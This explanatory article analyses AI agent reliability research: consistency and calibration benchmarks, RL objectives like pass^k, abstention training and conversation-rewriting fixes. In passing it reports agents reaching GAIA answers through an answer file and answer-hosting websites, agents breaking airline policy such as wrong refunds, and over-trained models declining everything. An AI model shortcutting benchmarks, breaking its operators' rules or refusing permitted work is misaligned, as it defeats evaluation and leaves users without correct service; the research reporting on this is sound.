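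The overall score also leaves out accuracy, in this case because the researchers want to measure reliability separately. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain in *New Paper* that accuracy is roughly about how often an agent fails, and reliability about what those failures are like. In Princeton's table for one of the two benchmarks, an agent with 25.7% accuracy has a reliability of 0.82, the same as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has 76.2% accuracy. Few people would call an agent reliable when it fails about three tasks in four, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

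### How the researchers tested the agents

The final version of the study, from June 2026, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted two sets of tasks. One set, GAIA, has 165 questions that people answer with over 90% accuracy but that take an agent several steps, such as searching the web, opening a spreadsheet and doing a calculation. The agent's answer must match the key, apart from small differences in format.

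The other tasks are τ-bench's customer-service conversations with an airline. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of the original 50 tasks and dropped the 24 with known faults. According to Princeton's description, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy. Some tasks were ambiguous, and others involved changes that were impossible because the dates were in the past.

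These faults affect measured predictability as well as accuracy, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.8% accuracy and 0.56 predictability on the original set, and at 71.8% and 0.78 on the cleaned one.

GAIA needed repairs too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues' *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard that accompanies the paper, explains that agents had access to a file containing the answers and in many cases went straight to websites that host the answers. The researchers blocked both routes. They also added a missing piece of software, without which the agent had failed every task involving an Excel file. Those failures would have raised the agent's outcome-consistency score, since it failed in the same way each time.

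The researchers planned to run each task five times, at temperature zero for models that allow it. They also tested each agent with five rewordings of every request, with changed data formats, and with faults injected into tool calls with a probability of 0.2. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings in the style of a real user, with typos, abbreviations and phrases like "latest census pls".

### Accuracy and overall reliability over time

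Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. The customer-service tasks showed moderate gains and GAIA hardly any. These are the dashboard's averages over both benchmarks for seven of the 15 agents:

| Agent | Release | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Robustness to rewording |
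|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 62.2% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 46.7% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
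| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

From Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.5 Flash, accuracy rose by 63 points and overall reliability by 0.16. Comparing these gains directly exaggerates how much faster accuracy improved, because a weak agent can score well on reliability by failing consistently, which leaves less room for improvement. It is fairer to compare how far each score fell short of perfect. The failure rate fell by about three quarters, from 83% to 20%, while the shortfall in reliability fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15, so accuracy still improved faster.

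Nearly four fifths of the rise in overall reliability between those two agents came from predictability. Consistency and robustness rose by only about 0.05 each.

### Consistent success and consistent failure

Claude 3 Haiku fails five tasks out of six, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 is higher than GPT-5.5's. The airline tasks show most clearly that a model can score high on consistency while usually failing. *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829, and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 20.5% and 0.761, so the older model failed exactly as often as the newer one succeeded.

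The numbers fit three runs of each task, although the paper describes five. An accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs, but no whole number of successes in 130 runs rounds to it. With three runs, a task scores 1 if all the outcomes agree and one ninth if they don't, so GPT-5.5 must have had the same outcome every time on 21 of the 26 tasks, and Claude 3 Haiku on 19. This difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance.

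But the same figures imply that GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three runs on 18 or 19 tasks, while Claude 3 Haiku did so on at most three. If reliability means getting correct results dependably, it improved greatly on these tasks. The small improvement that Rabanser and colleagues report concerns only how consistent, robust and predictable the agents were.

Running each task only three times also makes agents look more consistent than they are. A task that an agent passes half the time should score 0 for outcome consistency, but the agent will sometimes pass or fail all three runs by luck, and the task's average score will be 0.33.

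Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Smaller models failing the same tasks on every run could explain some of the pattern, but it can't explain why Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, scored 0.85 for outcome consistency while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.81, even though the two were almost equally accurate.

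Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but carry them out in a different order. Across the 15 agents, consistency scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for their order. Part of this gap is built into the metrics, since two runs can match in order only if they also match in mix. Differences in order make an agent's work harder to audit, but they don't matter to a customer whose flight is correctly rebooked.

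### Tool faults and reworded requests

Eight of the 15 agents scored a perfect 1.00 for robustness to tool faults, while scores for robustness to rewording ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that agents handle real technical failures better than rewording.

However, the two tests were not equally hard. In the paper's pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. Faults start on 20% of calls and all three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so the agent has to deal with a fault on about 2% of calls. Nine in ten of those faults are obvious errors such as timeouts, and the rest involve incomplete, malformed or empty data, which an agent might mistake for a real answer.

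The other test reworded every request. The results therefore show that rare, obvious faults do little harm, but they don't show that agents cope better with faults than with rewordings. A fairer test would make half of an agent's searches fail, or present half of a customer's bookings as the complete list.

When tasks were reworded, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to how much freedom each benchmark allows. An airline agent can do only a few things with a booking, so a slight misreading often leads to the same action. An agent searching the whole web may take a different path and build on the mistake.

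### Knowing when an answer is wrong

Calibration improved the most of the reliability scores in the table, and Rabanser and colleagues think training is making models less overconfident. Another possibility is that the models' confidence was always high and their success rates have risen to match it. An agent that reported 88% confidence after every airline task would have a Brier score of 0.38 with Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy and 0.83 with GPT-5.5's. The models' actual scores were 0.38 and 0.84, so higher accuracy alone could account for almost all of the improvement on those tasks.

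GAIA provides better evidence that some models estimate their chances of success more accurately than others. GPT-5.2 succeeded on only 33% of GAIA tasks but scored 0.81 for calibration, so it can't have reported high confidence on every task. Two other agents with similar accuracies, 31% and 32%, scored about 0.60.

Discrimination has improved less, though it is more useful for deciding what to check. *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a score of 0.57 for GPT-5.2 on the airline tasks, which rose to 0.72 for GPT-5.5. On GAIA, discrimination fell from 0.80 to 0.76. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate agent, averaged 0.54, so a manager who reviewed only the results it was least confident about would catch few more failures than by picking results at random.

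Rating a finished task is different from deciding whether to answer at all. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures the latter with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge and hallucination (stating made-up information as fact). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reported in April that GPT-5.5 had gained 14 points on the benchmark, but *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* describes the model as having difficulty telling what it knows from what it doesn't. GPT-5.5 had the second-best calibration of the 15 agents in the Princeton study, where it rated its work after finishing and could look back over any errors it had encountered.

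How much a model knows and how often it guesses are separate. Suppose one model knows 90% of the answers to a set of questions and guesses on 60% of the rest, while another knows 40% and guesses on 10% of the rest. If every guess is wrong, each model answers 6% of the questions incorrectly. The second model answers far fewer questions, but its users have more reason to trust it on a question they know is hard. Guessing is especially risky for an agent because it can base its next action on a guessed policy or account number.

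### Broken rules and rare disasters

Newer agents broke the airline's rules much less often. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 6%. The most common violations across all the models were financial, such as charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but on the dashboard, GPT-5.5 has a harm score of 0.40 on the airline tasks, which means its violations had an average weight of 0.6, above medium. That average comes from only five runs. Claude 3 Haiku's violations averaged 0.7, so GPT-5.5's main advantage was that it broke rules less often.

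GPT-4o judged safety from records of the runs. If it misses subtle violations that newer models are more likely to commit, the improvement in safety is smaller than it looks. If it flags legitimate actions as violations, the newer models may be safer than their scores suggest. The researchers plan to check the safety metrics against human judgments, which could show whether either error is common.

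A test of this size is too small to reveal the rarest failures, however good the judge. Even if an agent completed 78 runs without a violation, its true violation rate could still be almost 4%, at 95% confidence. Showing that a system meets the FAA's limit of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours would take far more evidence.

### How other choices could change the findings

Two benchmarks can't represent all the work people give to agents, and the same model can score very differently on each. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its consistency as 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on the airline tasks. Gains were larger on the more structured benchmark, so studies might find faster progress on routine office work with fixed procedures and none on open-ended research.

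The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and a different scaffold can greatly change a model's results. On another benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists an accuracy of 42% with the CORE-Agent scaffold, while *Claude Code* lists 78% for the same model with Anthropic's own coding agent. Princeton's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* attributes the increase to the change of scaffold and the correction of some grading errors. Those figures measure accuracy, but a scaffold that checks an agent's work before the agent acts could also improve reliability. If newer models benefit more from such scaffolds, the study underestimates progress.

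Rabanser and colleagues warn that temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the higher settings that sometimes give the best accuracy. It may also hide some of the progress from older to newer models, because any benefit would have gone mainly to the older ones. More of the newer models are reasoning models, which ran at their default settings because they don't let users set the temperature. The effect may be small, because Bjarnason and colleagues found that temperature zero never narrowed the spread of scores in their agent tests.

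The choice of metrics could matter most. The researchers fixed their list before running the experiments, so they couldn't have picked metrics to fit the result, but other reasonable choices lead to different conclusions. If discrimination replaced the Brier score in the overall average, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku would score almost the same (0.76 and 0.74) despite being two years apart. If the share of tasks an agent passes every time replaced outcome consistency, Gemini 3.5 Flash would be far ahead.

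## Ways to make models more consistent

Developers can change how they train a model, or leave the model as it is and change the text that reaches it.

### What reinforcement learning rewards

Developers teach models to solve maths problems, write code and act as agents largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

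Ordinary training tries to raise the average reward, which on a pass-or-fail task is the success rate p. A developer could instead aim for all of k runs to succeed (pass^k, or pᵏ) or for at least one to succeed (pass@k, or 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ). Training moves the model's internal settings in the direction that raises the chosen goal fastest. This direction is the gradient, written ∇, and the chain rule of calculus gives it for both alternatives:

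∇pᵏ = k pᵏ⁻¹ ∇p

∇[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] = k (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p

On a single task, all three goals point the same way, since anything that raises p also raises the other two. They differ in how much weight each task gets when a model learns thousands of tasks together. These are the weights for k = 4:

| Success rate now | Average | All four runs | At least one of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.004 | 2.916 |
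| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 1 | 2.916 | 0.004 |

Training for the all-runs goal favors improving tasks that the model already gets right nearly every time, while training for the at-least-one goal favors tasks that it rarely solves. Raising a task's success rate from 90% to 95% lifts its pass^4 from 66% to 81%, but hardly changes its pass@4, which is already 99.99%. *RSPO* (2025), which trains models for the at-least-one goal, points out that a model with a 50% success rate will fail ten times in a row less than once in a thousand. If ten tries are allowed, raising that success rate further would add little, but a user with one try would still get a wrong answer half the time.

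The gradient of p also depends on p. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) shows that it contains the factor p(1 − p), which is zero when the model always fails a task, because there are no successes to reinforce, and when it always passes, because there are no failures to discourage. Multiplying this factor by the weights in the table shows that ordinary training pushes hardest on tasks with a 50% success rate, the at-least-one goal on tasks at 20%, and the all-runs goal on tasks at 80%.

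Training for all-runs success from the start would therefore teach a model almost nothing about hard tasks. It would probably work better as a second stage, after ordinary training has raised most success rates above one half. Decugis and colleagues include an all-runs goal among the many they compare mathematically, but much of their paper is about raising pass@100, and focusing on tasks with success rates of 25% to 40% worked best for that.

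### Better first tries and fewer rare successes

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it better at problems it could already sometimes solve. The researchers compared models' performance on maths, code and questions about images before and after training. The trained models did better on one try, but the original models solved more problems when both had tens or hundreds of tries. During one training run, the share of training problems solved on one try (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) fell.

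Training a 7-billion-parameter model increased the number of problems in the Minerva maths set that it solved nearly every time, and reduced the number that it solved on 10% or 20% of tries. The number it never solved also increased. Training had therefore moved the model some way from the imaginary Model B towards Model A.

Lucky guesses don't explain much of the original models' successes after many tries, at least on GSM8K. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the benchmark's hardest problems, those that a model solved on less than 5% of tries. The original model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning.

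Later work disagrees about how general the pattern is. *What Broke & Why* (2026) repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family for about three dollars and calls the answer "decisive". Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. That fall would be a single problem in a test of 30, so it is weak evidence by itself. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a standard training method improved a much smaller Qwen model at every number of tries measured, raising pass@1 from 19.2% to 42.6% and pass@32 from 62.7% to 69.4%. But the trained model's lead shrank from 23 points with one try to 7 with 32, and the original might have overtaken it with more.

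Some of the replies explain how both results can occur. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found that some became solvable for the first time while others stopped being solvable. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even as the model learns to solve new ones. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

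*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 by giving the model a teacher's guidance on problems at or beyond its limit. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model's solutions extends what a model can solve, so this result is only a weak challenge to theirs. Results for agents conflict more directly. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that, under several training methods, trained models stayed ahead of the originals as the number of tries grew. Yue and colleagues had suggested that reinforcement learning might need practice over many turns to produce such gains.

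Much of this dispute concerns successes that a user with one attempt would almost never see. A model that solves a problem on 1% of runs has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If training eliminates those rare successes but raises the success rate on another problem from 60% to 95%, pass@256 falls, but the model becomes much more useful to someone who asks once. The studies agree that pass@1 rises, but most don't report pass^k, so the best evidence that models come to solve individual problems reliably is the shift towards success rates near 100% on Minerva.

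Ordinary training also has plenty of room left to improve reliability. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and with each one, the trained model's success rate on a single try was more than 40 percentage points below the share of problems that the original model could solve within 256 tries.

### Training on the worst runs

Another option is to train specifically on a model's bad runs. Researchers borrow a measure from finance called conditional value at risk, which is the average reward of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. The obvious way to raise it is to generate many answers and learn only from the worst, but *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that this wastes most of the computing, since training on the worst tenth discards nine answers out of ten. The paper proposes deliberately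 generating bad answers more often, so that the model gets more practice at avoiding rare failures.

Averaging the scores of the worst tenth of runs suits answers graded on a scale better than pass-or-fail tasks. If a model fails a task on more than a tenth of its runs, the worst tenth are all failures and average zero. A small improvement leaves that average at zero, so the measure provides no training signal until the success rate passes 90%.

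A developer also has to decide how cautious to be, which may vary by product. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model that takes the level of risk as a setting. This model did slightly worse than separate models trained for each level, which seems acceptable given that the developer only has to train and store one.

### Stable answers to reworded questions

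Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. The simplest approach is to train on several wordings of each question with the right answer. *RoParQ* (2025) did this with reasoning included in the examples, and small models became about as robust to rewording as much larger ones. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to make answers stable under rewording, and reports that few researchers had made this a direct goal of training.

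Rewarding agreement is riskier, because a model can be consistently wrong. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trains a model that answers from retrieved documents, and rewards it when its answers to different wordings of a question share words and phrases. Where a program can check the answer, the reward also includes accuracy. For long, open-ended answers, the paper rewards similarity alone, which would not discourage a model from repeating the same mistake in every answer.

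*One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) handles this risk more carefully. It trains agents to choose equivalent actions when someone renames or rearranges their tools. It keeps the agreement term separate from the reward for a correct action, so an agent can't earn a reward for consistent errors.

Training can also target the parts of an answer where small changes do the most damage. In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) gave extra weight to the difficult segments of each response. This raised scores by 4.4 points on a set of maths problems and by 2.7 points on a coding benchmark, compared with the same kind of training without the extra weight. These are gains in average accuracy, which don't by themselves show that a model gives the same answer to two versions of a question.

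### Training a model to wait for the details

In conversations, models often make mistakes because they answer before the user has given them all the information they need. Rewarding correct final answers does little to discourage this, because a model can sometimes earn the reward by guessing but never by waiting. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces RLAAR, a method that rewards a model for abstaining when it lacks information. The paper appeared at ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology.

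Training uses three kinds of exercise. In the first, the model gets a complete question in one message and earns a reward of 1 for solving it. In the second, the question arrives piece by piece, and the model earns the same reward if its last answer is right. In the third, the conversation stops before the user has revealed every piece, and the model earns 1 only if its last reply contains the word "Abstain". The model writes all its replies itself during these conversations, so training also includes the effects of its early guesses.

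Long conversations are too hard to begin with, since a model that almost never succeeds gets almost no rewards to learn from. RLAAR therefore follows a curriculum:

1. The model practises on complete questions until the researchers have a baseline for its average reward.
2. It moves to questions in two pieces, then three, and so on up to five. It advances each time its recent average reaches 80% of the baseline.
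3. It then practises on questions split into a random number of pieces, from one to five.

Li, Chen and colleagues trained three small open-weight Qwen models on 1,000 maths problems and 1,000 programming problems. By default, the user withholds something in 10% of the conversations. The researchers tested the models on Laban and colleagues' four pass-or-fail tasks. "Performance kept" is the score in Sharded divided by the score in Concat, averaged over the tasks. "Correct abstention" is the share of unfinished conversations in which the model indicated that it couldn't solve the problem yet, as judged by GPT-4o.

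| Model | Performance kept, before | After | Correct abstention, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 75.1% | 33.5% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8% | 71.9% | 23.0% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.6% | 76.4% | 30.5% | 67.6% |

A ratio like "performance kept" could rise because a model got worse at complete questions, but Qwen3-8B's Concat scores moved by less than four points on every task. Its Sharded score on database queries rose from 46.1 to 63.2 although the training included none, which suggests that it had learned a general habit of waiting. On actions, the other task outside the training material, the score rose only from 48.5 to 52.3, and the model still lost nearly half of its performance.

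Imitation worked much less well. Training Qwen3-8B on example conversations from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised its correct abstention to 49.0%, but the model kept 62.7% of its performance, almost the same as before. The curriculum also helped Qwen3-1.7B, which kept 71.9% of its performance with it and 63.2% without it.

Too much training on abstaining severely harms a model's performance. When information was withheld in half of its training conversations, Qwen3-1.7B abstained correctly 92.8% of the time but kept only 27.4% of its performance, less than half of what it kept before training. Li, Chen and colleagues explain that abstaining is much easier to learn than solving the problem, so the model ends up declining everything.

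The reward also treats every unfinished conversation as unsolvable, even when it can be solved as it stands. Without its last detail, the melting, the snowball problem looks complete and has a valid answer, three hours. Rewarding a model for abstaining there could teach it to hesitate over complete requests. The main results are averages, so they don't show how much the gap between good and bad runs narrowed. All three models are also far smaller than the leading ones, which may already be better at waiting to answer.

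### Rewriting the conversation

Most companies that build products on someone else's model can't retrain it, but they can change its input. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* proposes a mediator, a second model that rewrites the conversation so far as one complete request in the user's voice. The assistant answers that request without seeing the original conversation.

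The mediator follows a short set of rules, which another model writes by comparing failed conversations with single messages that succeeded at the same tasks. One rule is to collect figures and details only from what the user said and to ignore the assistant's speculation. The researchers used five examples of each task to produce the rules and left those examples out of the test.

The test used Laban and colleagues' four pass-or-fail tasks. Each instruction was run five times, with its pieces in a logical order. The mediator raised the average from 53.6 to 73.9 for GPT-4o-mini, from 48.5 to 72.6 for GPT-5.2, and from 60.8 to 81.9 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, a reasoning model. This recovered somewhat more than half of what each model had lost compared with complete instructions. The share of instructions on which all five runs agreed, whether right or wrong, rose by 14 to 17 points.

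The design is based on a theory about why conversations fail. A model has to work out what the user wants and then do it, and according to the paper, only the first step breaks down. Developers train models to be helpful and penalise evasive replies, so a model that lacks details assumes the user wants what an average user would. On this theory, bigger models and better training can't fix the problem, because the missing information isn't in the conversation.

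That is true halfway through a conversation, but not at the end, when the simulated user has revealed everything. RLAAR also shows that training can recover part of the loss. The theory explains well why models guess, but not why they stick to a guess after the user has contradicted it.

The mediator may have succeeded simply because the assistant no longer saw its own earlier mistakes. GPT-4o-mini scored over ten points higher on the same four tasks in Concat, where it got all the details in a single list, than it did with the mediator. The comparison isn't exact, since Concat used the researchers' tidy wording and the mediator had to work from the simulated user's messages. Still, a mediator should have to beat a baseline that just lists the user's messages. Ordinary summaries of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's average by only about one point, and a memory system that stores facts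 about the user raised it by three.

### Condensing the history

In longer chats, a model given a plain list of all past requests may answer the old ones again, as Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MT-OSC*. In their system, developed at Oracle, a second model works in the background, rewriting every four exchanges as one short exchange that replaces the originals. It follows hand-written examples of what to keep word for word, what to merge and what to drop. A simple rule prevents condensing when the user has supplied a lot of text and the assistant's replies keep referring to the same things.

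Singh and colleagues tested this on 752 conversations of 4 to 12 user turns from ten datasets. With Llama 3.3 70B as the assistant, scores rose from 81.1% to 86.8% on actions and from 83.5% to 84.8% on maths. They fell from 94.2% to 92.2% on a test of remembering earlier instructions, and from 8.6 to 7.9 out of 10 on conversations that explore one topic in several directions. Across the ten datasets, the difference in performance was not statistically significant.

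Even some of the gains may be noise. On database queries the score rose by 2.5 points, although the history shrank by only one token on average because most of those conversations were too short to condense. The stronger argument for MT-OSC is that it cut the history by up to 72% in ten-turn chats without a clear loss of quality. It may also help more in messy conversations, since the gain was up to seven points when the researchers inserted irrelevant remarks.

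### Marking which messages matter

*SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole history and marks each of the user's earlier messages with a number and a label of "confirmed" or "uncertain". The method first gives each message a relevance score. Closeness in meaning to the goal makes up 60% of the score, words shared with the goal 20%, and nearness to the middle of the conversation 20%, since models tend to neglect the middle. A message's number is the sum of its own score and the scores of all the messages after it. The model sees these annotations when it writes its final answer.

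In tests on three tasks with five runs each, the average score rose from 53.3 to 68.7 for GPT-4o-mini, from 57.3 to 75.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 63.1 to 73.2 for Llama 3.3 70B. Unreliability (U) fell in seven of the nine model-task combinations, but not by much. Averaged over the three tasks, it fell from about 30 to 23 for Gemini and stayed at about 23 for GPT-4o-mini, which leaves both well above the limit of 15 that Laban and colleagues propose. GPT-4o-mini's improvement was therefore mostly a higher average rather than a narrower spread.

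The scores probably do not work for the reason given. On 25 maths problems, GPT-4o-mini averaged 68.0 with the full method and 60.8 with random numbers in place of the scores. Scores based on meaning alone did worse than the random numbers, at 56.8. In the worked example, the method labels the question "uncertain". The annotated prompt may help mainly by making the model reread the whole conversation before it answers.

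SeDT and the mediator both have results for GPT-4o-mini on the same three tasks, from slightly different starting points:

| Task | Without → with the mediator | Without → with SeDT |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 45.5 → 85.7 | 46.7 → 73.0 |
| Maths | 64.9 → 77.7 | 62.9 → 74.4 |
| Python functions | 51.4 → 66.9 | 50.4 → 58.8 |

The mediator does better on all three, though it needs examples of earlier failures and successes. SeDT doesn't need examples, but someone has to specify what kind of answer the user wants. SeDT also adds its scores only at the final turn, so an app would have to either detect when the user had finished or redo the scoring after every message.

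### What greater consistency costs

Reinforcement learning usually makes a model's output less varied. This hurts people who can use variety, such as a programmer with good tests or a writer who wants ten different titles. Raising the model's temperature afterwards makes its output more random but doesn't fully undo the change. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its output was as unpredictable as the original model's, and it still solved fewer problems than the original when both had many tries.

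A model that always waits for details also interrupts more, declining to answer four times when a user reveals a request over five messages. RLAAR teaches a model to abstain but not to ask a useful question, so a product would still have to turn each abstention into a question like "How many do you need?" The intent-mismatch paper argues that users generally expect a provisional answer straight away, so its mediator leaves the assistant's tendency to answer unchanged.

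Setting a single refusal rate during training is awkward because a medical service and a quiz app may need different rates. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the model's confidence scores instead. It calculates the confidence threshold that lets the model answer the most questions without exceeding a given error rate. It then rewards the model for scoring right answers above that threshold and wrong answers below it. Because training covers several error rates, each operator could choose a threshold later without retraining the model.

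Fixes made outside the model use extra computing for as long as the product runs. Setti and colleagues count two or three extra model calls per answer for the mediator and at most one for SeDT. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends having a model reword each question itself and compare its answers, which means generating several answers to deliver one. MT-OSC is the exception in long chats, where the shorter history eventually saves more tokens than the condensing uses. With a 4,000-token history, Singh and colleagues estimate that the reply would also begin about a second sooner.

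## The argument that builders should make reliability a primary target

Laban and colleagues contrast the effort that has gone into Olympiad maths and PhD-level questions with the uneven answers that ordinary users see. Rabanser and colleagues likewise recommend that developers optimise agents for reliability and not just for capability. Neither paper sets out the whole case in one place, but it can be put like this:

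1. Users normally get one run, so a model's best run is the wrong guide to its value.
2. Rising capability does not bring reliability quickly enough.
3. Small error rates compound over long tasks.
4. Users and application developers can't repair unreliability well enough from outside the model.
5. Unpredictable failures cost more than their frequency suggests, because someone has to check every answer.
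6. Therefore, builders should make reliability a primary target of training, alongside peak performance.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, accepts part of this argument. He said on a Google developers' podcast in August 2025 that models able to win medals at the Mathematical Olympiad still made mistakes in school maths, and he named this inconsistency as an obstacle to artificial general intelligence. That leaves open how much peak performance a company should give up to make its models more consistent.

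### When one success is enough

A model's best run is very useful to anyone who can recognise it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, October 2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so about 9% of them led to posted results. That success rate would make a customer-service agent useless, but it gave mathematicians hundreds of new results, and they didn't have to read the failures.

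A little algebra shows when a low success rate pays. Suppose each run costs c, each check costs v, and a run succeeds with probability p. Getting one good answer takes 1/p runs on average, so it costs (c + v)/p. If the job would cost h without the model, using the model is worthwhile when

p > (c + v)/h

This assumes the check is always correct and a failed run does no harm beyond the time spent running and checking it. If a job takes five hours by hand and each run and check together take five minutes, a success rate of 2% is enough to save time. If checking takes four hours, the model has to succeed more than 80% of the time.

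For an unsolved problem, h is enormous, so an attempt can be worthwhile even when p is tiny. But checking sometimes takes considerable effort. The Xena Project's "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (November 2026) reports that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer can check. The others needed expert readers, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error.

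The release is weaker evidence for the value of variable models than it first appears, because OpenAI selected successes across 4,000 different problems rather than the best of many runs on one problem. A model that solved the same 9% of problems every time and never solved the others would have produced just as many results. The release does show that a high average isn't necessary when failures are easy to discard.

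The premise about single runs therefore holds when people can't easily check an answer. This is the case for most questions people ask a chatbot, since someone who could easily check often wouldn't have needed to ask.

### Whether capability brings reliability anyway

Builders might not need to aim for reliability if it improves with capability. In Laban and colleagues' single-message tests, the most capable models were also the most reliable, a pattern the researchers say was already known. At the extreme, a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence.

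Rabanser and colleagues raise this objection to their own argument. They reply that it is correct for perfect agents but "practically vacuous", because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Imperfect models with the same accuracy can still differ in how manageable their failures are, as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 did in Li and colleagues' tests.

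The worry goes back at least to *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024), which compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition and anagrams. The larger and more heavily trained models gave more right answers, but they also gave plausible wrong answers to questions that earlier models would have avoided. Users couldn't count on a model to make no mistakes at any level of difficulty, even on questions that people found easy. Those models are long obsolete, and the best current ones are right on about 97% of single attempts in Humanity's First Exam, so the paper is better read as history than as a description of today's products.

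In their article about the study, Rabanser and colleagues list ways they could be wrong. One is that 99% accuracy might be good enough, even if the remaining 1% of failures are completely unpredictable. But where the stakes are high and the agent works alone, they think accuracy has to reach three to five "nines" (99.9% to 99.999%) before reliability stops being a concern, and they don't think agents based on language models are on track for that.

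Reliability could also be improving slowly compared with accuracy but still quickly in absolute terms. A straight line through their results would reach 100% reliability in three years. They reject that projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

Between Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash, released 26 months apart, the shortfall in the Princeton group's overall reliability score fell from 0.31 to 0.15. Two data points aren't enough to show whether the shortfall is falling linearly or exponentially. A linear decline would eliminate it in another 26 months, but if it halves about every 26 months, it won't reach 0.01 until about 2034.

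That score also excludes accuracy, and the failure rate fell by about three quarters over the same period. GPT-6.2 Astra's answers to short questions also hardly vary from run to run. So improving capability does improve reliability for some kinds of work.

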